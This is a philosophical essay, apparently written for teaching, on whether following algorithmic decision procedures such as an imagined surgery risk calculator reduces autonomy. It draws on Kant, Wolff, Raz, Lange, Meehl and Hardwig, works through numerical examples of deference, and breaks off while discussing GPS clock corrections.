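# Whether Relying on Algorithmic Decision Procedures Diminishes Human Autonomy

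## What would it mean for a decision procedure to subjugate a person?

A decision procedure is a fixed method that turns inputs into a verdict or a recommendation. Banks use them to sort loan applications, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and hospitals use them to decide which patients a surgeon should see first. Most of the people who act on the outputs, and most of those whose lives the outputs change, could not reproduce the reasoning behind them. Philosophers discussed whether this reduces anyone's autonomy (roughly, governing one's own life by reasons and values one can endorse on reflection) in other forms long before computers. The question is now standard in debates about artificial intelligence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 international experts, includes "loss of human agency and autonomy" among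 its risks.

The charge of subjugation is that someone who acts on a verdict whose reasoning she cannot follow has handed part of her life over to something outside her, even if the verdict is good. She cannot tell when the guidance is wrong, because she never knew what made it right. Immanuel Kant made an early version of this complaint in his 1784 essay *What Is Enlightenment?*, which mocks people who find it comfortable to let a book think for them, a pastor act as their conscience and a physician prescribe their diet.

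The reply appeals to trust in science. Hardly anyone can check the physics behind a bridge or the pharmacology behind a pill, yet few people think they surrender self-government by crossing the bridge or taking the pill. In *Inscrutable Processes* (2021), the philosopher Marinus Ferreira writes that he could in principle train until he understood why his doctors' advice is sound, but that this would take prohibitive time and effort, and the advice is no less appropriate because he hasn't done it. Ferreira thus treats the physician as a partner in a division of labour, rather than as a guardian, as Kant does in his essay.

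### From checklists to learned models

The simplest decision procedure is a checklist. Before an operation, a nurse confirms the patient's name, the site of the incision and any allergies, and the surgeon does not begin until every item is ticked. A weighted formula also assigns points to each item. It might give two points for an age over 75, one for high blood pressure and three for an earlier stroke, and anyone with more than four points would see a specialist.

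A formal theory of choice is broader, since it is meant to cover any decision. The best known is expected utility theory. To apply it, one scores each possible outcome, multiplies the score by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option and takes the option with the highest total. Suppose a patient scores outcomes from 0 to 100. An operation offers her a 95 percent chance of a recovery she scores at 90 and a 5 percent chance of a complication she scores at 10, so its total is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 10 = 86. Waiting offers an 80 percent chance of staying well, which she scores at 100, and a 20 percent chance of serious harm, which she scores at 20, so its total is 84. According to the theory, she should have the operation. If the chance of staying well were 85 percent, waiting would total 88 and she should wait instead.

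Engineers build a learned model by choosing a goal and a set of past cases. A training process then adjusts a very large number of internal weights until the outputs fit those cases, so nobody writes the rule. In one of Ferreira's examples, a model sorts business loans by their similarity to earlier loans with known outcomes. It may use customer reviews to predict repayment, along with many other features too faint for a loan officer to use. The people who built such a model can describe it in outline, but they cannot explain why it put a particular applicant in a particular risk category. Opacity is the usual word for this condition, in which the people who rely on a procedure cannot follow or explain how it reached a particular output. Opacity comes in degrees, since even a patient who can add up the points in a weighted formula may not know why a stroke counts for three.

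An algorithm is a decision procedure specified exactly enough for a machine to carry out. A checklist with the item "patient looks unwell" is not yet an algorithm. The legal study *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that usage of the term varies, but it makes a distinction that is important here between outputs that take effect automatically and outputs that a person sees before deciding, as when a bank employee grants or denies a loan based on a credit assessment.

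The running example is an imaginary program, the surgery calculator, which estimates a patient's risk of serious harm without an operation and recommends for or against operating. Whether it is a points formula or a learned model affects how much of its reasoning a doctor can follow, but not how free anyone is to ignore the result. For example, a hospital can dismiss staff for skipping a transparent checklist, while a patient can ignore the recommendation of an opaque neural network.

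### What self-government requires

Agency and autonomy are often mentioned together, as they are in the experts' list of risks, but a person can have agency without autonomy. Agency is the capacity to set ends and act on them, and it is hard to lose. As Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), nobody can form an intention without treating her own judgement about what to do as authoritative, even if her whole judgement is that she should take someone else's advice. A patient who does whatever the surgery calculator recommends is still an agent, because she has decided to follow it. But she may still fail to govern herself, and Buss and Westlund compare this possible failure to that of a political leader who holds office while others make the decisions.

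Most accounts of autonomy start from two kinds of conditions, competence and authenticity, which John Christman sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025). Competence covers abilities such as rational thought and self-control, together with freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity requires that the desires and values a person acts on be in some sense her own.

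The most influential account of authenticity is reflective endorsement, which Harry Frankfurt developed. People have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug but want even more to stop wanting it, so when she takes it, she acts on a motive she rejects. On Frankfurt's view, she would govern herself if she acted on a desire she wanted to be moved by. Critics object that a manipulated or oppressed person may endorse her desires only because the manipulation or oppression shaped her endorsement too. Her endorsement would then need its own check, that check would need another, and so on in a regress. The strict version of the view also has the awkward result that an addict who does not object to her addiction counts as autonomous.

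One repair makes autonomy depend partly on how a person came to have her values. Christman's own account, in *The Politics of Persons*, requires that she would not feel alienated from her basic commitments if she reflected on them and their history over time and in varied conditions. Another repair replaces this self-reflection with a test of whether her motives respond to reasons. By that standard, a patient who follows the surgery calculator but would stop if it recommended removing a healthy organ is more autonomous than one who would still follow it.

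Relational theorists raise a different objection, that the conditions discussed so far are all internal to one person's mind. The philosopher Marina Oshana describes a woman who chooses to be the "angel of the house". She has no say in important family decisions, and she has never acquired the education or contacts that would let her leave. Oshana stipulates that the woman has thought it over and finds the life gratifying, but denies that she is autonomous, because other people hold the power over how she lives. Oshana contrasts her with a successful and financially independent woman who longs to live under a controlling partner but in fact runs her own affairs. Oshana counts this second woman as autonomous despite her alienation. The standard objection, which Christman also records, is that such a view is no longer neutral about how to live, since it implies that someone who freely enters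 a strict religious order lacks autonomy, whatever her reasons were.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, a chapter of their book on automated decision systems, decline to pick a winner. They notice that Christman and Oshana mostly agree about which treatment wrongs people, even where they explain the wrong differently, and they build a combined account on the overlap. It makes a good working definition. Autonomy, on this account, requires two kinds of independence:

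- Procedural independence is the inward part: enough self-awareness and understanding of the world to form plans and act on them, and some degree of authenticity. Rubel and colleagues do not make authenticity strictly necessary. They treat alienation as evidence, which other facts can outweigh, that something has gone wrong.
- Substantive independence is the outward part. A person needs a range of options worth having, control over meaningful areas of her life, some financial and social security, and room to hold values that more powerful people dislike without paying for it.

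When someone has one part without the other, as the contented angel of the house does, the combined account identifies which part is missing but does not settle the old dispute over whether to call her "autonomous". That limitation seems acceptable for judging algorithms, because a patient or a doctor can lose one kind of independence and keep the other.

Rubel and colleagues also distinguish local from global autonomy. Their character Ali has global autonomy because she runs her life more or less as she pleases, but she lacks local autonomy at work, where her employer keeps assigning her to projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for others. Another character, Bari, lacks global autonomy because her family and community have fixed her duties in advance, though she has local autonomy in how she carries them out. A single decision procedure will usually threaten local autonomy, but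 one that governed a person's credit, job and medical care together might also threaten global autonomy.

### Depending on something and being under its control

The working definition does not require self-sufficiency. Rubel and colleagues observe that business partners may need each other's expertise without either losing substantive independence. Dependence becomes a problem when others make arbitrary demands, require a person to act against her values or without adequate grounds for belief, or undermine her ability to act for her own reasons. Their test is whether a person could agree to the dependence as part of relationships and other goods worth having.

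The distinction between dependence and subjugation is central to the dispute. A person depends on a source when she needs the knowledge it provides, and is subjugated when her will is placed under another's control. A diabetic depends on the chemists who standardise her insulin, but they have no say in how she spends her day. If a relative holds the only key to the medicine cabinet and sets conditions for opening it, she depends on the same drug but is now under the relative's control.

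Research on assistive technology supports the same view. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) reports that similar arrangements of help could feel either empowering or oppressive, and attributes the difference to whether users had meaningful authority over the terms of that help. This is evidence about how the arrangements feel, and a person can feel free while someone else manages her. Still, it suggests that how often people rely on a device is a poor measure of its effect on their autonomy.

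The word "subjugation" is hard to apply to a procedure, because a formula has no will for anyone to be under. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) similarly conclude in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* that AI systems are not moral agents and cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone, and that the duties lie with the people who design and use them. If that is right, the claim that an algorithm subjugates someone could mean either that a person or organisation controls her by means of the algorithm, or that she has stopped governing herself and nobody in particular has taken over. The second, broader failure is traditionally called heteronomy, rule by something other than oneself. As Laitinen and Sahlgren point out, Kant counted both blind obedience to authority and enslavement to one's own passions as forms of it. Control by others and failure to govern oneself need different remedies,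 though Kant's essay treats them together because he thought that people who are too lazy to think make it easy for others to set themselves up as guardians.

### Three people and one calculator

Suppose a patient has an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may rupture. The surgery calculator estimates her risk of serious harm without an operation at 4 percent and recommends against operating. How this affects a person's autonomy depends on their role in the decision.

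The first case is a patient who found the program herself and chose to consult it. She may ignore its output, which is only a piece of evidence for her. Her substantive independence looks safe as long as she can still get the operation or a second opinion, and as long as the hospital has not deceived her by quietly tuning the program to save money. (Whether the program weighs the risks as she would is a separate doubt, about authenticity.) The remaining questions are mostly procedural: whether she understands what a 4 percent risk is, and whether she would stand by her reliance on the program if she thought about it. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on human-like AI, frames the issue as the "authorship" of a decision. It describes how a person can gradually lose authorship through long use, as she stops formulating her own reasons and stops consulting people who might disagree with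 her. On that view, the patient's outward consent does little to show that the decision is her own. The warning applies better to a companion that someone talks to every night than to a calculator she opens once, but a patient who ran every medical choice through the program would have reason to take the warning seriously.

The doctor whose hospital instructs her to follow the calculator faces something closer to an order. She may think 4 percent is too low for this patient and be able to say why, but the instruction keeps her from acting on her reasons. If the hospital formally lets her overrule the program, it matters whether she can do so in practice. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes a warning that people may "rubber stamp" such decisions because they lack time, context or skill, and adds that they may follow the computer to reduce their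 own responsibility. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on how people interact with AI, distinguishes material autonomy, which is real authority to decide plus the practical capacity to use it, from perceived autonomy, which is the sense of being free. A doctor with an override button and four minutes per patient may have perceived autonomy without material autonomy. Her loss is local, like Ali's, and the control over her comes from the hospital. Printed guidelines with the same instruction attached would constrain her just as much. She might also approve of the rule, having seen colleagues misjudge such cases. Christman would then find little wrong, while Oshana would still want to know what happens to a doctor who disagrees.

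The third person wants the operation but cannot have it, because her insurer refuses to pay when the calculator's estimate falls below 5 percent. She has not deferred to anything, and she may never have heard of the program or may think it worthless. Her competence and values are intact, so questions about whether she trusts too easily or reflects enough don't apply to her. She has lost an option in a matter that could kill her. Not every lost option is a serious loss of autonomy, and Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow the philosopher Charles Taylor's remark that having to stop at a red light hardly counts as one. Surgeons' time is also scarce, and a careful human committee would have to turn some people away too. But the stakes here are high, and letting her choose among three brands of painkiller, which is roughly the freedom Bari has, would not help much.

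Much of the research on keeping humans in charge of algorithms does not address this patient's situation. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects that the literature on human oversight usually centres on the operator, and that whether a physician or a judge exercises sound judgement with AI support is not the only central question. Even if a hospital trained its doctors to use the calculator critically and gave them real authority to overrule it, the insurer's threshold would still stand. The comparison with physics does not settle her case either. An accurate estimate would bear on whether the refusal is justified, but she could fully accept the figure of 4 percent and still object that the decision to run that risk should be hers. A reason she can contest, an appeal to someone with the power to reverse the decision, or another insurer would help her.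 Without any of these, she is exposed to what political philosophers call domination, power that its holder can use over her without effective check, and she could escape it without any change to the program.

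## Can a person follow a better judge and still govern herself?

The patient who looked up the surgery calculator herself may well defer to it, whereas the patient whose insurer refuses to pay never did. To defer is to believe or do something on a source's authority rather than on one's own judgment. If she has good grounds to think that the program's assessments of aneurysms are better than hers would be, following it means acting on a conclusion she did not reach, but she will probably do worse if she insists on reaching her own. Philosophers worked out the main arguments about this choice while thinking about governments, where whoever claims to know better usually also claims a right to be obeyed.

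### Wolff's argument against authority

Robert Paul Wolff (1970), in *In Defense of Anarchism*, argued that nobody can accept another's authority and remain autonomous. His argument goes like this:

1. People who can choose, and can reason about their choices, are responsible for what they do. They have a continuing obligation to work out for themselves what they ought to do, and an autonomous person is one who meets it.
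2. Authority is the right to command, which brings with it a right to obedience.
3. To obey someone is to do what he says "because he tells you to do it".
4. Anyone who acts for that reason has let another person's word settle what she ought to do, instead of settling it herself.
5. An autonomous person therefore cannot accept that anyone has authority over her, and no state has a legitimate claim to her obedience.

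The answer depends largely on Wolff's narrow definition of obedience. A robber with a gun has the power to take a wallet but no right to it, so handing it over is not obedience. A person is also not obeying if she acts because an order made her realise that she ought to do the thing anyway. Wolff writes that on a sinking ship he might follow the captain's orders about the lifeboats because confusion would do general harm. But he would follow a fellow passenger for the same reason if everyone else did, which means he is not treating the captain as an authority.

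An autonomous person may also take advice, provided she judges for herself whether it is good. Wolff says she can learn about her moral obligations as a mathematician learns from colleagues, by following arguments she had not thought of, but not as people learn about distant places from an explorer, whose reports they have to take on trust.

By this standard few patients are autonomous about their health, and Wolff accepts that. He says that when he puts himself in his doctor's hands, he commits himself to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes. He gives up some autonomy, though only about his health, and he stays responsible for what he does. He thinks this is sometimes reasonable, and even wonders whether it is ever reasonable to refuse in a world so full of technical expertise. So even if Wolff's argument is sound, it implies only that the patient loses some autonomy by following the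 calculator, not that she should ignore it.

Wolff's remarks about the doctor are hard to reconcile with his remarks about the captain. The passenger follows orders because he understands that disobedience would cause chaos, but the patient also has a reason she understands, since the doctor knows more medicine. Wolff could reply that the passenger decides afresh with each order, while the patient has agreed in advance to do whatever the doctor says. If that is the difference, she can use someone else's knowledge without losing autonomy as long as she keeps asking whether to go on using it. Wolff does not say this himself. He also does not defend the obligation his argument starts from, and he admits in his preface that he has taken an entire ethical theory for granted. The accounts of autonomy in the previous section are less demanding. They require competence and some degree of authenticity,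 and someone can have both without settling every question personally.

### Raz's reply

The most influential reply comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who asks in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Placani sets out the parts of this view in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (2021). To illustrate them, suppose a panel of surgeons decides which patients should have operations.

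According to the dependence thesis, the panel should base its decisions mainly on reasons that already apply to the patient, such as her risk of a rupture and the dangers of surgery, and not on the hospital's wish to fill an empty operating theatre.

Under the normal justification thesis, one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the second would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the first person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The panel meets this test if patients who accept its decisions fare better than patients who decide for themselves.

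According to the pre-emption thesis, the patient should let the panel's verdict replace the reasons the panel was meant to weigh, rather than add it to them. Suppose she wants the operation because aneurysms run in her family. The panel has already considered her family history, so if she weighs it against the verdict, she counts it twice. Raz compares this to a court judgment, after which the parties cannot go on litigating the same dispute. His term for a reason not to act on certain other reasons is "exclusionary reason", and he says such reasons win "not by weight but by kind". They exclude only reasons within the authority's scope, so the patient can still act on a reason the panel was not meant to weigh.

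Raz adds an independence condition, under which an authority is legitimate only on matters where it is better to get the right answer than to decide for oneself. In Placani's example, a yacht club's board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about inflatable toys loses nothing by letting the board decide, but the condition might fail if deciding were an important exercise of her autonomy. Even a matchmaker with an excellent record would presumably have no authority over whom anyone marries.

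Surgery is a harder case. If following the calculator would greatly reduce a patient's chance of dying, getting the decision right seems to matter more than working it out herself. But it is her body, and she may reasonably not want to run the operation's risks. Walker (2020) argues in *Value of choice* that medical ethicists concentrate on the act of choosing and overlook that having the opportunity to choose is sometimes important. If he is right, a hospital can often respect both concerns by leaving the decision with the patient, who may follow the calculator if she likes. A hospital that took the decision away would deprive her of something valuable, even if it chose exactly what she would have chosen.

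Sometimes there may be no way to compare the two values. A patient may be unable to say, for example, how many percentage points of added risk are worth accepting to make her own decision about an operation. Placani notes Raz's concession that where the values cannot be compared, it is undetermined whether a person is under authority. That is an uncomfortable result for a theory meant to establish when people should defer, and it seems likely to arise in medical decisions.

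In *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, Gur (2024) observes that Raz does not dispute Wolff's premise that autonomy is morally important, only his claim that authority is incompatible with it. But Gur concludes that even if the service conception succeeds, it does so by balancing one aspect of a person's autonomy against another, so that one gives way. This seems right about the calculator. A patient who wants above all to stay alive may pursue that aim more effectively by following the program, but she takes less part in working out how to pursue it, and the gain in effectiveness does not cancel that loss. *Against Raz on authority, autonomy, and rationality* (2019) goes further, arguing that legitimate authority as Raz conceives it is incompatible with any plausible conception of rationality and autonomy.

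Wolff and Raz disagree less about actual governments than their dispute suggests. Gur explains that Wolff considers the idea of justified authority morally unsound, while Raz thinks some authorities are legitimate but doubts that people have a general obligation to obey the law.

### Does a formula command anyone?

Knowing better than someone does not obviously give one a right to order her around. Kenneth Einar Himma raises this objection to the normal justification thesis in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right* (2007). He argues that the thesis neither gives an individual a reason to accept an authority nor explains when a state is legitimate.

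McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, reconstructs a counterexample from Stephen Darwall and Raz's reply to it. Darwall imagines that he would save for retirement more sensibly if he treated a financial expert's directives as binding. The expert passes Raz's test, but she has no right to his obedience. If he ignores her, he may be foolish, but he violates no duty to obey her.

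Raz agrees that the expert has no practical authority, the kind that gives people reasons to act by telling them to. He says she has theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe. Once she has told Darwall which fund is best and he believes her, he knows as much about that choice as she does, and he gains nothing more by treating her word as an order. Raz makes an exception for directives that themselves change what people have reason to do. Drivers have no particular reason to prefer the left side of the road, for instance, until a legislature chooses it. McBride tries to identify the principles behind Raz's reply and does not judge whether it works. If it does, it answers Darwall, but it also concedes that much expertise is not authority in Wolff's sense.

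The surgery calculator resembles the financial expert. Once the patient believes its estimate of 4 percent, she has what the program can offer, and there is no further order for her to obey. Himma (2024), in *The Nature of Authority*, holds that authoritative directives come from rationally competent, personal beings who issue them under a claim of right, and Wolff likewise says that authority resides in persons. A formula is not a person and cannot claim a right to command, so it has no authority on either view. A thermometer that reads 40 degrees may give a parent a decisive reason to call a doctor, but it does not order her to call one. The same is true of the calculator's recommendation, even if its makers phrased it as an instruction.

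A hospital that instructs its doctors to follow the calculator does claim authority, so Raz's tests apply to the hospital. It might pass them even in some cases where a doctor can see that the calculator is wrong. For example, it may need all its doctors to apply one standard so that patients with the same condition get the same treatment and nobody gains by shopping around for a lenient doctor. The instruction then gives the doctor a new reason to comply, as the traffic law does. But if Himma and Darwall are correct, the calculator's accuracy alone wouldn't give the hospital a right to her obedience.

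The patient acting on her own is therefore not obeying anyone, so Wolff's argument doesn't strictly apply to her. His underlying worry still might, because she could treat the output as final without asking whether she should.

### Knowing when to follow

Raz holds that nobody can be an authority unless the people subject to it can find out, through reasonable inquiry, that it meets the conditions of legitimacy. Placani doubts that they can. One of her arguments relies on the difference between believing something and accepting it as a basis for action. In an example she borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone believes that a very tall ladder is stable but will not rely on this until she has checked it, because so much is at stake. People can also act on assumptions that they do not believe. Placani argues that Raz's test shows at most that someone would do well to act as if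 an authority were legitimate, which is no reason to believe that it is.

Raz could answer that an authority is legitimate because it helps people do what they have reason to do, so evidence that it helps them is evidence that it is legitimate. In any case, the objection has little force against someone who only uses a calculator. She needs to know how often it is right, but she needs no belief about its legitimacy because it has no authority over her.

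Placani's complaint that Raz never fully explains "right reason" is more troublesome here. People cannot easily tell whether an authority brings them closer to right reason if they do not know what it requires. A hospital can check the calculator's risk estimates against its records of which patients came to serious harm without an operation. It has no similar record of which patients *ought* to have had the operation. The patient therefore has better grounds for deferring to the estimate of 4 percent than to the recommendation that goes with it. She would also need some idea of how reliable she is to know that the program is more reliable, and most people have no track record of decisions about aneurysms.

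Another problem for pre-emption is that people without general expertise sometimes happen to know something important. Raz exempts experts from deferring in their own field, so a pharmacologist need not defer to the law about which drugs are safe. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, objects that ordinary people can also spot errors, because they sometimes have what he calls accidental expertise, special information about a particular case. For example, a government reasonably bans travel between districts during a pandemic. A woman's relative lives a few streets away, just across the boundary, and is suffering without proper care. She knows nothing special about epidemics, and the government had to draw the boundary somewhere, but most people would think she should cross it. Nobody could list all such exceptions in advance. To find out whether her case is one, she has to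 deliberate about the reasons that pre-emption requires her to set aside.

Raz allows that people may disobey when an error is so clear that they can see it without deliberating. Quigley replies that many errors are only suspicious. His example is the early advice on face masks in 2020, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended them for medical staff but not for the general public. People with no medical training could see that the advice was inconsistent, but they had to think about it, and the agency still had far more expertise than they did.

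Quigley proposes that people should follow good laws by habit. He defines a habit as automatic, trainable and open to interruption by unusual circumstances. For example, a commuter takes the same route every day without thinking, but when she sees construction in the road, she considers all her reasons, excluding none. Quigley argues that such a habit does better by Raz's own standard because it saves people nearly as much deliberation and leads to fewer bad mistakes. He accepts that a habit can become so entrenched that it stops responding to anything.

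A doctor could follow the surgery calculator in the same way. If she would stop and think when something was amiss, she meets the standard on which autonomy is a matter of responding to reasons, even on the many days when nothing interrupts her. But a habit like this is only as good as the clues that interrupt it. The travel ban states where its boundary runs, so the woman can see that she lives just on the wrong side. An estimate of 4 percent comes with no such warning when it is wrong. (Whether doctors in practice notice the cases that should give them pause is an empirical matter for a later section.)

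### The track-record argument

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended pre-emption from action to belief. On her view, an expert's judgement should replace a layperson's own reasons on a question. On the rival total evidence view, the layperson should weigh the expert's judgement together with her own reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, gives the name AI pre-emptionism to the view that some AI systems deserve the kind of deference Zagzebski describes. He means reliable systems that are far better placed than their users to answer questions in some domain.

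Setting aside evidence is odder than setting aside a reason for action. A doctor can decide not to act on her own reading of a scan, but that reading is still evidence about whether the patient has an aneurysm. Defenders of pre-emption therefore need to explain how ignoring evidence could bring anyone closer to the truth. Their usual answer, the track-record argument, is that when a source reliably outperforms someone, she will be right most often if she adopts all its answers, and mixing in her own to any degree will make her less accurate.

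Suppose a doctor and the surgery calculator each predict, yes or no, whether certain patients will come to serious harm without an operation. The doctor is right in 70 percent of cases and the calculator in 85 percent, and their errors are independent, so the doctor does no worse on the cases the calculator gets wrong. Multiplying the rates gives the expected share of cases for each combination of right and wrong predictions. For example, both are expected to be right in 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5 percent of cases.

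| | Calculator right | Calculator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 59.5 | 10.5 |
| Doctor wrong | 25.5 | 4.5 |

The doctor and the calculator give different answers in 36 cases, and the calculator is right in 25.5 of these. If the doctor always adopts its answer, she scores 85. But suppose she wants to keep some say, so she overrides the calculator in half of the 36 cases, chosen at random. She gets 12.75 right in the 18 cases where she adopts its answer and 5.25 right in the 18 where she overrides it. Adding the 59.5 cases in which both were right, she scores 77.5, which is 7.5 lower than the calculator's score and halfway between that score and her own.

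This loss does not depend on assuming that the errors are independent. If the doctor were right only in cases where the calculator was right too, their answers would differ in just 15 cases, and she would be wrong in all of them. Overriding the calculator in half of those cases would again lower her score by 7.5. Independence does affect how much she could gain by choosing her overrides well. She could gain nothing if her errors overlapped with the calculator's in this way, but if the errors are independent, she is right and the calculator is wrong in 10.5 cases. She would score 95.5 if she could identify all of them.

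Quigley quotes a similar argument from Raz against deferring only partly. Someone might try to allow for her own bias by treating an authority's reasons as, say, 20 percent stronger than they seem to her. When this changes her mind, she makes mistakes as often as the authority does, and when she still disagrees, she makes them as often as she did before. Quigley objects that Raz assumes she has no other relevant information, though such information would distinguish the cases in which she should keep to her own judgment. He suggests that she might disobey only when she is, for instance, more than 75 percent confident that she is right, rather than merely 51 percent.

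The calculation also supports the total evidence view in one respect. When the doctor and the calculator give the same answer, it is right in 59.5 of 64 cases, or about 93 percent. When they differ, the calculator is right only about 71 percent of the time. A doctor who ignored her own opinion would be 85 percent confident in every case, and so would miss a difference that could help her decide when to order another scan before a risky operation. If all she knows is how reliable each of them is, she should always adopt the calculator's answer, but her own opinion should still affect how sure she is of it.

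### Lange's conditions and the broken leg

Lange accepts that AI pre-emptionism is appealing, since some systems are very accurate in narrow domains and do not get tired. But he argues that the standard objections to pre-emption apply more strongly to AI than to human experts. Experts can overlook something that a layperson knows, and an AI system's good record may lead people to assume that it has already considered whatever they know. People can also get stuck trusting a bad authority, and Lange thinks this is especially likely when automated systems shape what they see and show no hesitation or self-doubt. Finally, a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with a human colleague's can usually reconstruct some of the colleague's thinking, but if she replaces it with an opaque model's output, she may have no grounds for her diagnosis.

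Not all of these worries apply to the surgery calculator. It has no influence over what else a patient reads, and estimates of 48 percent for one patient and 4 percent for another at least convey uncertainty about what will happen to them. Lange's point about overlooked information matters most here because it shows when the track-record argument fails.

He recommends that people defer to a suitable system by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference if any of four conditions holds:

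- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, as when a doctor uses the calculator for a child although its makers tested it only on adults.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees. If two independent programs were each right in 85 cases out of 100, then in the cases where they gave opposite answers, each would be right half the time.
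- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange calls this a total evidence view, but it is closer to pre-emption than the name suggests. If none of the four conditions holds, the user defers, and her ordinary opinion about the case has no effect on the verdict. This also follows from the calculation. Lange expects that watching for exceptions will keep experts in practice, but he does not test this. He also thinks few current AI systems deserve default deference, although some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

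The classic example of an exception comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, best known for evidence that simple formulas often match or beat expert judgement. In the 1950s, he imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. The formula gives a very high probability, but then someone learns that the professor has just broken his leg. A sensible person would disregard the formula, even if it had been right every week for years.

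Several things support this override. The broken leg is a definite fact that anyone could check. It is not among the formula's inputs, because professors break their legs too rarely. And its effect is so large and well understood that nobody needs a statistical study to know its direction. Lange's condition about overlooked reasons covers only part of this, because the new fact must also make it likely that the estimate is wrong. The patient's eye colour is probably not among the calculator's inputs either, but that is no reason to doubt its estimate.

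For the surgery calculator, a broken leg might be a scan from this morning showing that the aneurysm has grown quickly since last year's measurement, the only one the calculator used. The doctor and the calculator disagree in 36 cases. Rapid growth might show up in 8 of the 10.5 where she is right and in only 2 of the 25.5 where the calculator is right. If she overrode the calculator in those 10 cases and followed it in the rest, she would gain 8 correct answers and lose 2, raising her score from 85 to 91.

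Suppose the doctor instead has a vague feeling that a patient "looks like a bad case". She has it in a third of the cases where she and the calculator disagree, and equally often whether she or the calculator is right. If she acts on it, she overrides the calculator in 12 cases, gains 3.5 correct answers and loses 8.5, and her score falls to 80. Yet the feeling may seem just as convincing to her as the scan. Meehl worried that experts free to override would find broken-leg exceptions everywhere. When the doctor and the calculator disagree, the calculator is right about 2.4 times as often, so acting on a sign raises her score only if the sign is more than about 2.4 times as likely to appear when she is right as when the calculator is right.

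Whether she can tell that the calculator has missed something depends partly on the kind of program. With a points formula, she can read the list of inputs and see that growth is not among them. With a learned model, she may have to guess, because the model could have picked up rapid growth indirectly, for instance from how often doctors had ordered scans for the patient. She can still rerun the program with the new measurement, if it accepts one. A hospital that forbade all overrides would make her act on last year's scan even when she had this morning's. One that allowed overrides for any reason would also permit the 12 bad ones. A hospital could instead let her overrule the calculator whenever she can name a checkable fact that the program did not have and say why it matters, and then record how those patients fare.

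## How is following an algorithm like trusting a scientific theory?

A doctor who overrules the surgery calculator only when she has a new scan usually follows it without knowing how it reached its estimate. Defenders of this kind of reliance point out that she accepts most of what she learned at medical school in much the same way. She did not run the trials behind the drugs she prescribes, and nobody knows exactly why some of those drugs work. If she can accept all this and still think for herself, it is not obvious why following the calculator should be different.

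### Believing on other people's evidence

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He can imagine how he would get the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much to gather in one lifetime.

Hardwig's formula for the situation is that person B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe something. Suppose a cardiologist tells a patient that her irregular heartbeat is harmless. The patient believes it because the cardiologist trained for years and has studied the recording. These are reasons to trust the cardiologist, but Hardwig argues that they are not evidence about the heart. The medical case for "harmless" gets no stronger when the patient hears about it,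 and a chain of people trusting one another has to end with someone who has looked at the evidence. Many philosophers would reply that an expert's opinion is itself a kind of evidence, and the track-record argument depends on this view. Hardwig concedes in a footnote that the answer depends on what "evidence" means, but says that most of his argument needs only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's.

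People can depend on experts even for beliefs they could never check themselves. Hardwig believes that relativity is correct, but he struggled with first-year calculus and suspects that he could never follow the proof, however long he studied. He still thinks his belief is rational. If it were not, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational too, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

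The opposing ideal is Kant's maxim that one should think for oneself. Hardwig calls this romantic, because someone who tried to follow it everywhere would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient can check her doctor by asking other doctors, but then she is relying on them. She can also raise objections, though only someone with the relevant training can tell whether they are good. Hardwig concludes that she should usually not make up her own mind, which is close to what Zagzebski later defended as pre-emption. He allows her to refuse to defer if she has grounds to think that the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. When the experts disagree, he thinks she should suspend belief or admit that she is choosing without a rational basis.

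Scientists, like outsiders, rely on work they haven't checked themselves. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper on short-lived particles, which had 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, told Hardwig that about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched millions of pictures to find 47 events of the right kind. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in their own paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results called for it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig sees two ways to describe this. Either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or the community knows things that no single member does.

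### A sailor and her satellites

Suppose a sailor uses a satellite receiver to steer her boat into an unfamiliar harbour in fog. Each satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts the time and its position. The signal travels at the speed of light, so its delay gives the distance to the satellite. The receiver needs at least four satellites because it must calculate the error in its own clock as well as three coordinates of position. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so an error of one microsecond in a satellite's clock would make the measured distance wrong by about 300 metres.

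Relativity affects the satellites' clocks in two ways. Their speed makes the clocks run about 7 microseconds a day slower than clocks on the ground, but the weaker gravity at their height makes them run about 45 microseconds a day faster. According to a page from Ohio State University, the net gain is 38 microseconds a day, and without a correction, a position would be wrong after two minutes. After a day the error would be about 11 kilometres.

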